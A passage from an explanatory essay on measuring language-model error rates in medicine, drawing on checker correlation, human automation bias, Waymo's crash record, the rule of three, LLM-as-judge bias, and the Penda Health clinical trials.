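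The hospital produces 2,000 faulty summaries a year, and 5% of missed errors harm someone. Independent checkers would miss two errors a year, enough to harm one patient every ten years, while checkers with the shared blind spot would miss about 100 a year, enough to harm five patients annually.

Models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. The researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that shared right answers would not inflate the result. On one leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas picking at random from three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, which a hospital would be most likely to choose.

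These figures describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong. They don't directly measure how often a checker accepts the first model's errors, which is what a hospital needs to know. The hospital can find out by giving the checker a few hundred known errors from its own system. Models from different companies may still make the same mistake if they learned from the same web pages, so giving the checker different information, such as the patient's record or a current drug database, probably helps more than choosing a checker from another company.

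Checkers also raise false alarms. Suppose a checker catches 90% of faulty summaries but also flags 5% of sound ones. If 2% of the hospital's 100,000 summaries are faulty, the checker raises 6,700 alarms, of which 1,800, or 27%, are real. If a better model cuts the share of faulty summaries to 0.1%, the checker still raises about 5,100 alarms, but only 90 of them, fewer than 2%, are real. Doctors who find nothing wrong 98 times out of 100 will soon stop reading the alarms carefully.

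A false-alarm rate of 5% may be optimistic. According to Radar Digital, the AI grader that marked most of the ShellBench tasks agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions. That grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models tested, so it marked its own work.

### Human reviewers

Most plans for using AI in medicine and law rely on a professional to read the output and take responsibility for it, but people are much worse at checking than the planners assume. Professionals do know things that no model does, such as what the patient looked like that morning.

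Biro and colleagues tested this directly in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They asked 20 doctors to answer simulated patient messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors and sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. The 10% miss rate in the hospital arithmetic therefore looks optimistic.

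Experienced people are better at catching wrong answers, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. Many of the radiologists would presumably have read the same images correctly without a suggestion.

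Vigilance also seems to fall as errors become rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If doctors reading summaries behaved the same way, cutting a model's error rate from 10% to 1% would reduce undetected errors only about fivefold. But the volunteers searched pictures rather than reading text, and nobody seems to have measured how often doctors or lawyers miss errors that occur once in 1,000 documents.

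Published papers suggest that reviewers miss even obvious signs of AI-generated text. Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals* describes a search by the news site 404 Media that found 115 articles containing the chatbot phrase "As of my last knowledge update". Nobody knows how many such phrases authors and editors removed before publication, so this count can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

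To keep their X-ray screeners alert, airports insert images of fake weapons into the scans. A hospital could similarly plant known errors in some summaries and remove them before anyone treats a patient. Errors would then be frequent enough for doctors to stay alert, and the hospital could measure the share of errors its doctors miss, which it can otherwise only guess.

### Which facts have a cheap, strong check

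Checking costs little when someone has already recorded the right answer in a form that a program can search, or when a program can recalculate it. It becomes expensive when a person has to interpret a text, and sometimes there is nothing to check against until it is too late:

| What needs checking | Check | Typical cost | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof, or a property of a program | Proof checker | Some computing time, once the code exists | The theorem may not be the one that matters |
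| A dose worked out from a patient's weight | Recalculation by ordinary software | Almost nothing | The recorded weight or the formula |
| Whether a cited case or paper exists | Database search | Under a minute | The source may not support the claim |
| A laboratory value quoted in a summary | Comparison with the record | Under a minute | The record itself |
| Whether a case supports a legal argument | A lawyer reads it | Minutes to hours | The lawyer's judgment |
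| Whether a summary omits something important | A doctor reads the whole record | Much of the time the summary was meant to save | Whatever the doctor overlooks |
| Whether a diagnosis is right | More tests, or waiting | Days to years | The patient may already have come to harm |

Even simple checks help only if someone carries them out. The AI Incident Database includes a report on researchers who asked ChatGPT, then running the older GPT-4o model, questions based on 21 retracted medical imaging papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. A program could compare every cited paper with a list of retractions before the answer reaches the user, which is safer than relying on a busy doctor to click on the link.

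Once a hospital automates the easy checks, nearly all the remaining risk comes from errors that software can't easily check for. Suppose that half of its 2,000 faulty summaries a year contain a wrong number or allergy that software can compare with the record, and that the software misses one in 1,000 of these. The other half contain omissions and misinterpretations, and doctors miss 30% of them. The software then misses one error a year, and the doctors miss 300. If 5% of missed errors do harm, those 300 harm 15 patients. Better software would barely reduce that harm. To harm no more than one patient a year, the hospital would need doctors who miss only 2% of the omissions and misinterpretations, or a model that makes about 15 times fewer of them.

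## Using self-driving cars as a comparison

Self-driving cars are the closest precedent for software that learns from examples and has to work without human supervision where a mistake can kill someone. Critics of language models cite the industry's years of missed deadlines, while optimists point to the driverless taxis that now carry passengers.

### From desert races to paying passengers

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle over a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle travelled a little over seven miles. Five vehicles finished a course of similar length in October 2005, and in 2007 six finished a race through mock city streets with other traffic. Google hired engineers from those teams and in 2009 began its own project, which became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016.

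Many people expected driverless cars by about 2020. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use its driverless cars within five years. Marcus quotes a 2016 New York Times article that began "Autonomous cars have arrived." In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis by the end of 2020. By then, the only driverless taxi service open to the American public was Waymo's, which had started in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020 with a few hundred cars.

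Waymo's main rival was Cruise, which General Motors controlled. In August 2023 California regulators let both companies run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car ran over her, stopped, and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

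Waymo grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) reports more than 500,000 rides a week and over 4,000 vehicles this September, and by November Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas. By Waymo's count, its cars drive over 4 million miles a week, which is only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive.

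### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They were in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while Waymo estimates that human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. They were in 183 crashes that injured anyone, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,024 expected of human drivers. These counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

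| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's total. In IEEE Spectrum's 2023 article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a former safety adviser to the federal road safety agency wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have rear-end crashes at about twice the human rate. Waymo's rate of rear-end crashes that injure someone is now about half the human rate, although the earlier claim covered several companies and wasn't limited to crashes with injuries.

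Three serious crashes is a small number, so chance could have affected it a lot. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the true reduction is about 85% to 99%. Deaths are even rarer, at around one per 100 million miles for American drivers, and Waymo has not driven far enough for us to conclude much about them.

Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, using the same method on 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek, and Waymo's summary reports 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians and 82% fewer to cyclists. The newer figures cover nearly five times the distance and are slightly better.

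Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to match. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, but a careful driver would have to be in only a fifth or a sixth as many injury crashes as average to match Waymo.

The percentages also depend on how dangerous the local drivers are. Waymo's cars have similar injury rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles (0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles), but the reductions are 90% and 65% because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped. So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the streets where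 they operate, but little evidence about other roads.

### Recalls and investigations

Waymo's cars also make mistakes that hardly any human driver would. In May 2025 the company recalled about 1,200 of them because they could run into chains and gates. In December it issued another recall, which for these cars usually means a software update, because the cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the company had finished installing it. The agency is also investigating a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

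Road works have been a similar problem. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo paused freeway trips in May 2026, reported more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones, and resumed the trips later in the year. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, calling the trips "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide.

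Two recalls followed, apparently covering all 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed lanes, a problem for which Waymo has no permanent fix yet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The other recall concerns hand signals from police. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says this recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view.

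None of this contradicts the crash figures, which count only collisions and don't cover freeways. But it shows how a system can do better than people on average and still repeat a particular mistake, even after its maker has tried to correct it. Similarly, a hospital's model could make fewer errors overall than its doctors but keep misreading one kind of allergy note.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving software team from 2017 to 2022. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he recalled a ride in one of Google's cars in about 2014 that went perfectly. The public didn't get a driverless service for another six years, and he considers the work far from finished. He explains the delay as a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of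 the time has two, and so on.

A perfect ride is weak evidence that a self-driving car is extremely reliable. A car that made a serious mistake once every 500 miles on average would still complete 96% of 20-mile demonstrations without making one.

Each nine divides the error rate by ten. If a nine takes *T* years, getting from an error rate of *e*<sub>1</sub> to a lower one of *e*<sub>2</sub> takes:

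years = *T* × log<sub>10</sub>(*e*<sub>1</sub>/*e*<sub>2</sub>)

Karpathy guessed that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 13% of its answers wrong on AA-Omniscience. At the pace Karpathy guessed for Tesla, that share would fall to 0.2% in three to four and a half years and to 0.01% in five to eight years.

These dates are close to the earlier ones based on error rates halving every eight months, because that pace adds one nine every 2.2 years. The agreement is probably a coincidence, since Karpathy was making a guess about cars. But the comparison shows that the march of nines is less pessimistic than it sounds, because equal work for each nine means that errors keep falling by the same proportion, which is what most optimists expect.

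Strong pessimism would be justified only if each nine were harder than the last. If the first takes two years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, three nines take 14 years instead of six. But even if each nine takes more work, it may not take more time. A developer that doubles its engineering effort could get through each nine faster, and AI already does much of the leading laboratories' programming.

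### Average performance and rare disasters

Alyssa Vance's *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022) argues that self-driving cars have been delayed because tests of AI measure average performance, while driving requires disasters to be extremely rare. Researchers treated 99.9% on a standard test of reading handwritten digits as close to perfect. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If they make 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal. The most reliable language model that Vance mentions failed about once in 33,000 attempts.

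Several readers objected that drivers don't make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile, because they can correct most bad decisions with a later one. This is a good objection, and the earlier harm formula makes it precise. If a driver makes a bad decision once in 10,000 times, fails to correct one in 1,000 of those, and one in 1,000 of the uncorrected ones kills someone, then one decision in ten billion causes a death. Vance's figure for people therefore measures harm after corrections, while the figure for the language model includes every failure, so comparing the two makes the gap look far larger than it is.

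Waymo's record supports the objection. Its cars had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or about one per nine billion decisions, using Vance's count of 100 decisions per mile. No single model in the car needs to be nearly that reliable, because the car rechecks the road many times a second and can brake if an earlier prediction was wrong.

Vance's point about testing still stands, because a good average score reveals very little about rare disasters.

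### Situations that nobody prepared for

Marcus blames the delay on edge cases, situations too unusual to appear often in the training data. In 2016 he gave the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades still knows to stop and wait, but a car may have no category that fits. His 2023 essay added the examples of a driverless car that got stuck in wet concrete and ten others that stalled in traffic after losing contact with their control center. He wrote that "there's always something new", however much data a company collects.

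Edge cases matter because there are so many kinds. If there were 1,000 kinds and each came up once in a million miles, a car would meet one about every 1,000 miles. Fixing one kind would remove a thousandth of the problem. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that the company's fleet meets things every week or month that a driver might see once in a lifetime.

Yarrow Bouchard, who once expected Tesla to solve self-driving with enough data, argued in late 2025 that nobody had solved it. Tesla had collected vastly more driving data than anyone else, but its cars still couldn't drive themselves everywhere. Waymo had about 2,000 cars, although its 2018 agreements with two carmakers allowed for up to 82,000. Its cars drove only on selected streets and relied on detailed maps and remote staff. Bouchard concluded that if deep learning couldn't handle rare situations on the road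 after so much investment, people should doubt that it would soon handle other complicated work.

Waymo's fleet has more than doubled since then, so the argument from its size is weaker. Waymo still relies on the maps and the remote staff. But a car doesn't always need to handle an unusual situation correctly to be safe, even though Bouchard and Marcus both require it to handle every one. As another of Vance's readers pointed out, a driver who sees something strange ahead can slow down. That works for a parade, a fallen tree and many other things that the software can't identify.

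This caution helps explain how Waymo could have so few serious crashes without eliminating edge cases. Caution works less well when the software doesn't detect that anything is unusual, as may have happened in the closed freeway lanes, or when stopping is itself dangerous.

### The optimistic reading

Optimists draw a different lesson from the same history. For most of the past decade, critics could point to missed deadlines and say that the remaining errors were the hard ones. They were right about the errors, but the service still arrived, about three years after Brin's deadline and with a better crash record than human drivers have. It started in a limited area with easy weather and then spread.

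Marcus's prediction shows how hard the outcome was to predict. He called California's 2023 decision to let Cruise and Waymo expand an accident "waiting to happen". Cruise had an accident within two months and later closed. Waymo, which got the same permission for the same city on the same day, went on to build the record described above. Anyone who judged the technology by Cruise or by Waymo's early rides would have been wrong about the other company.

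This suggests that buyers of language models shouldn't assume that one company's results apply to another's product. It also supports the idea that a system can become safe enough for a restricted use long before it can do everything. Whether a hospital can restrict a language model as effectively as Waymo restricts its cars depends on how similar language models and self-driving cars are.

### Three ways in which they are alike

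Waymo's limited service area resembles a narrow use, such as answering questions about a few hundred drugs. In both cases the developer can test the system on most of what it will encounter. But a car's limits are easier to enforce because software can check its position against a map. When freeways became a problem, Waymo could remove them from the route planner. There is no similar way to check whether a question falls within the tested use. For example, the right answer to a pharmacist's question about a permitted drug may depend on a herbal remedy that the patient mentioned but the tests didn't include.

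A self-driving car that stops when its software can't resolve a situation is doing something like a language model abstaining, but stopping is usually riskier. IEEE Spectrum describes a Cruise car that braked halfway through a left turn because its software wrongly predicted where an oncoming car would go. The oncoming car hit it, injuring passengers in both. Stopped robotaxis have also blocked fire engines, and the car that dragged the pedestrian was trying to pull over safely. A language model that replies "I don't know" leaves the user no worse informed than before, although a doctor in an emergency may lose time.

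Language models and self-driving cars share a weakness, since both rely on the software to recognize when it needs to stop. *LLMs, anthropocentric thinking, accuracy, and self-driving* argues that people usually show when they are unsure, for example by hesitating, while chatbots and driverless cars act the same whether their information is good or poor. People therefore trust them too much. Waymo's cars are now a partial exception because they ask for help, but those that entered closed lanes kept driving.

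Waymo's remote staff do a similar job to the people who review a language model's output. When a Waymo car can't tell which lane to take, it can stop and have a person choose one. Karpathy says that "we haven't actually removed the person, we've moved them". In hospitals, a doctor is usually supposed to read every summary, but Waymo's staff get the cases that the software has flagged, so they don't have to stay alert through thousands of correct decisions. A hospital could copy this by having its model pass uncertain questions to a pharmacist, but then nobody would check the answers the model was confident about. Waymo can accept that because its software's confident decisions are rarely dangerous. The tests described earlier don't show that the same is true of language models.

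### Four ways in which they differ

A self-driving car has to act within a fraction of a second, but people often have time to check a language model's output before using it. For example, someone can take a day to look up every case cited in a legal brief. Much of the reliability that Waymo had to build into the car can therefore come from checks outside the model. This advantage is lost when a patient acts on a chatbot's answer at home, or when an agent sends an order before anyone has read it.

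But crashes are much easier to notice than false statements. The cars' sensors record collisions, and NHTSA requires companies to report even minor contact that allegedly causes damage. Waymo can therefore count its failures, study each one and change the software. The hospital in the earlier example can learn from the faulty summaries its doctors catch, but it has no record of the 200 a year they miss.

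Driving mistakes that don't cause a crash are harder to count than crashes. Cameras on school buses recorded many of the cars that failed to stop, and a passing driver filmed the attempt to overtake the police. Without those recordings, the public might not have known about either problem. False statements in medicine and law are more like these mistakes than like crashes.

Driving also has a well-measured human baseline. States have collected crash reports and estimates of miles driven for decades, yet comparing self-driving cars with human drivers still required corrections for unreported crashes and for which streets the cars used. Most written work has no comparable baseline. Researchers have estimated how often doctors misdiagnose patients, but hardly anyone has counted the errors in summaries that doctors write. A hospital would therefore have to measure its own staff's error rate before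 it could say whether a model was better.

Finally, the questions a general chatbot gets vary more than the situations a self-driving taxi meets. A taxi passes the same intersections thousands of times, and the laws of physics limit what the other cars can do. A chatbot may get a question nobody has asked before, in any language and on any subject, possibly with a false assumption in it. But some uses of language models, such as copying laboratory values from a record into a table, are much narrower than city driving and involve fewer surprises. The variety of questions is therefore a strong argument against trusting a general chatbot with medical advice, but a weak one against using a model for a small, well-defined job.

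### What the comparison says about timing

We can't use the history of self-driving cars to predict when language models will become reliable enough, because the answer depends on which year we count from. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, Google began in 2009, and Karpathy had his perfect ride in about 2014. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, which was 34, 11 or 6 years later. Adding those delays to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives 2056, 2033 or 2028. If the goal is a car that can go anywhere a person can, nobody has reached it yet.

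Waymo is also the only clear success to learn from. Uber, Apple, Cruise and Ford's partner Argo AI all gave up, and a forecast based only on Waymo leaves them out. Even Waymo's steady growth misled people. In 2025 eWeek calculated that, at the current rate, Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026. MATR reported about half that in September, though its figure was a minimum, and Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet numbers.

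Language models could improve faster or slower than self-driving cars did. A developer can release a better model to everyone at once, without building vehicles or mapping cities. But Waymo expanded one area at a time, needed a permit to carry passengers in California, and had to withdraw from freeways when regulators lost confidence, while chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people before anyone had measured how often they were wrong about medicine.

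The comparison supports some caution about impressive demonstrations, since cars took years to get from a perfect ride to a public service. It also counts against the claim that machine learning can never be reliable enough where lives are at stake, because self-driving cars already meet the standard of the average driver on city streets in five metropolitan areas. Finally, it suggests that unsupervised use of language models is more likely to come first in narrow jobs whose errors someone can count, and much later, if at all, in a chatbot that answers any medical question from anyone.

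## Designing tests that would settle the question

Suppose a hospital pharmacy checks 1,000 of a model's answers and finds no mistakes. A model that gets one in 400 answers wrong on average would still pass this test about 8% of the time. The pharmacy therefore has to work out how many answers to check before it can rely on a clean result.

### The rule of three

By the earlier formula for an error-free document, a model with an error rate of *p* gets *n* answers in a row right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, if its errors are independent. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some limit, a tester needs so many answers that a model at the limit would get them all right only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × *p* ≈ 3 when *p* is small. So if the tester finds no errors:

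highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If some errors turn up, the test has to be longer:

| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed with no errors | With one error | With three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

Testers should plan for some errors, because even a very good model can fail a test that allows none. A model that errs on average once in 100,000 answers has a tenth of the error rate allowed in the last row, but it would still make at least one mistake in 30,000 answers about a quarter of the time.

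The pharmacy also needs more test examples if it wants assurance about several kinds of error at once. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes this point about amounts, account identifiers and currencies, which can each be wrong separately. To be 95% sure that the error rates for doses, allergies and patients' names are all below 1 in 10,000, the pharmacy would need about 41,000 examples of each without an error.

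Drug regulators already require the rule for estimating the risk of side effects that nobody observed in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Studies of language models in medicine are often far too small for the rule to give a useful limit on the error rate. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease* reviewed 11 studies and found that only two had measured hallucination. One of those two reported no made-up answers to 60 questions from caregivers, which is compatible with an error rate of up to 5%.

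### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers on American roads had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, which would be slightly too few even if they had caused no deaths.

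Measuring a death rate takes much longer than ruling out a high one. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the exact formula.

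Traffic injuries are about 70 times as common as traffic deaths, so a self-driving car could demonstrate with about four million injury-free miles that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hospital testing a language model can likewise rule out frequent minor errors long before it knows much about rare, serious ones.

Language models are faster to test than cars because a computer can produce 30,000 answers in an afternoon, but checking those answers takes much longer. The two people who checked claims for HalluHard needed about five minutes per claim. At that pace, checking 30,000 claims would take one person 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

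### Related questions, changing users and new versions

The rule of three assumes that each test question is drawn independently from the questions people will ask, but models' errors cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about a juggler, 82% of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, came from versions in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. A tester who left out that fraction would have missed most of the errors.

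Clustering makes a large test less informative than it looks. Suppose the pharmacy checks 30,000 answers, 20 for each of 1,500 patients, and errors about the same patient have a correlation of 0.2. The usual correction divides the sample by 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, which leaves the equivalent of 6,250 independent answers. If all 30,000 are right, the highest plausible error rate is about one in 2,000, rather than the one in 10,000 it would be if the answers were independent.

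Because errors cluster, a tester can also measure the error rate precisely with fewer answers. Kim and colleagues' program first tests a random selection of versions, records which names and numbers produced errors, and uses those more often in the next round. It then corrects for the unequal selection by weighting the errors. If one kind of question makes up 1% of real use but half of the test, each error on it counts as a fiftieth of an error. On one problem, the program measured the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as precisely as an ordinary test with 156 times as many answers.

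Needing fewer answers is valuable, since Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with reasonable precision would normally take about ten million. But the method needs questions that a program can vary and mark. It would suit dose calculations much better than record summaries, since the program could change the drug, the patient's weight and the kidney function.

Users also change. Suppose pharmacists wrote all the test questions, but patients later ask 1% of the questions in actual use, and the model gets 5% of the patients' questions wrong. Those errors alone would add five per 10,000 answers, five times the limit in the last row of the table.

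New versions of the model are another problem, because each one restarts the count of checked answers. A hospital that checks 100 answers a day and gets an update every three months collects about 9,000 answers per version, which can at best rule out error rates above one in 3,000. The hospital can ask the vendor not to change the model, but then it misses any improvements. Or it can test the new version on the old questions, which is quick because the right answers are already known. It must keep those questions secret, though, or the developer may train on them.

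### When the grader errs more often than the model

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that researchers saw no harm from a drug to ask how thoroughly they looked. With language models, the one looking is often another model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out how such a grader distorts a result. In terms of errors:

measured error rate = *e* × *s* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

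If a model's true error rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of wrong answers but marks 2% of right answers as errors, the measured error rate is 2.09%. An answer key with 2% mistakes would distort the result about as much.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *s* and *f* from answers that people have marked, then solving for the true rate:

*e* = (measured error rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

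This works well when errors are common, but when they are rare, a tiny mistake in *f* can make the estimate badly wrong. If *f* is really 1.9% instead of 2%, the same measurement implies a true error rate of 0.22%, more than double the rate implied by 2%. Measuring *f* to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 75,000 right answers marked by hand, so the pharmacy might as well have people check the model's answers directly.

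Graders that miss errors are more dangerous than graders that raise false alarms, because they make a system look more reliable than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI grader that monitored agents handling real transactions and caught only about a fifth of the patterns of failure. Without human checks, a measured failure rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate. If those checks showed that the grader caught a fifth of individual errors, 30,000 clean verdicts would rule out only error rates above one in 2,000.

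A grader may also be better at marking one company's model than another's. Fiedler tested this on multiple-choice questions, scoring a perfect grader 1 and one that does no better than chance 0. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one small model and 0.09 on answers from another. When Fiedler applied the same correction to both models, one comparison ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. A buyer comparing two vendors therefore needs human-marked answers from both.

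*Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a small set of answers graded by people with a large set graded by a model, and adjusts the pass mark for the grading model's mistakes. This limits the chance of certifying an unreliable model. The method is good for telling whether a model errs 5% or 10% of the time, but showing that errors are as rare as one in 10,000 will still be hard with a grader that has a 2% false-alarm rate.

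### Blind audits of real answers

To find out how often a model is wrong in a particular hospital, experts should check a random sample of its real answers, including those that passed the normal checks. The experts should not know whether a model or a colleague wrote each text, because they might check one kind more carefully than the other. Two experts should mark part of the sample separately to show how much the result depends on who marks it.

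Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and treat patients without a doctor present. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to comment on a clinician's notes. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report that Penda's own quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no unsafe advice.

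In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of trained doctors reviewed 1,469 random records from the same version of the tool. They found hallucinations in 3.4% and potentially harmful advice in 7.8%. If the first team had applied the same standard to similar cases, it would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice. If it had counted only advice that raised a major safety concern, which the panel found in 2.5% of records, the chance would have been about 8%. So the two groups probably disagreed about what counts as harmful.

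The panel's figure isn't definitive. One reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns, and a later check found that many of the 37 were judgment calls. Most involved omissions, such as failing to object to a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down.

Of the 115 harmful pieces of advice, 67 appeared at least partly in the clinicians' final notes. That suggests a miss rate (the *m* in the harm formula) of 58%, although some of those mistakes originated with the clinicians. Follow-up reviews found that no patient was harmed as a result.

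### Releasing a model in stages

A hospital can collect this evidence without putting many patients at risk. At first, the model answers real questions in the background and nobody treating patients sees the replies, which Penda calls shadow mode. If experts find no serious errors in 1,500 answers, the serious error rate is probably below 0.2%, and a few staff can start to use the model while someone else checks each answer. If they find none in 15,000 answers, the rate is probably below 0.02%, and the hospital can let more staff use the model with only spot checks.

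The hospital should log every error and decide beforehand how many would halt the release. Otherwise it will be tempted to treat each error as an exception.

Early use can also reveal faults that no set of test questions would. When Penda introduced a second version of its tool in January 2025, staff watching clinicians at work found that its feedback arrived too slowly because the system was sending so many requests to the model at once. Engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds.

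Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that no company could test self-driving cars over enough miles before release to prove them safe, so they recommended regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### The Penda Health trials

Finding out whether patients are better off with a model requires comparing clinicians who have it with clinicians who don't, not just counting its errors. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. The tool can evidently help, but only such a comparison can show how often.

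Penda made such a comparison in early 2025. It randomly gave half of the clinicians at 15 clinics the new version, which reviewed their notes automatically and interrupted them with a red alert when it detected a serious problem. Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of them. The reductions below come from the main study period, and the error rates are calculated from the published figures:

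| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are large improvements, but the raters judged written notes, not patients. The tool encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, which may have earned better ratings even where the care was the same. The raters also disagreed a lot about what counted as an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

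The study also tested more than the software, because Penda coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues in acting on red alerts. In the first month, before Penda did this, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could have been due to chance. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% of the rest, a difference that could also have been due to chance.

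A later trial in the same network measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it.

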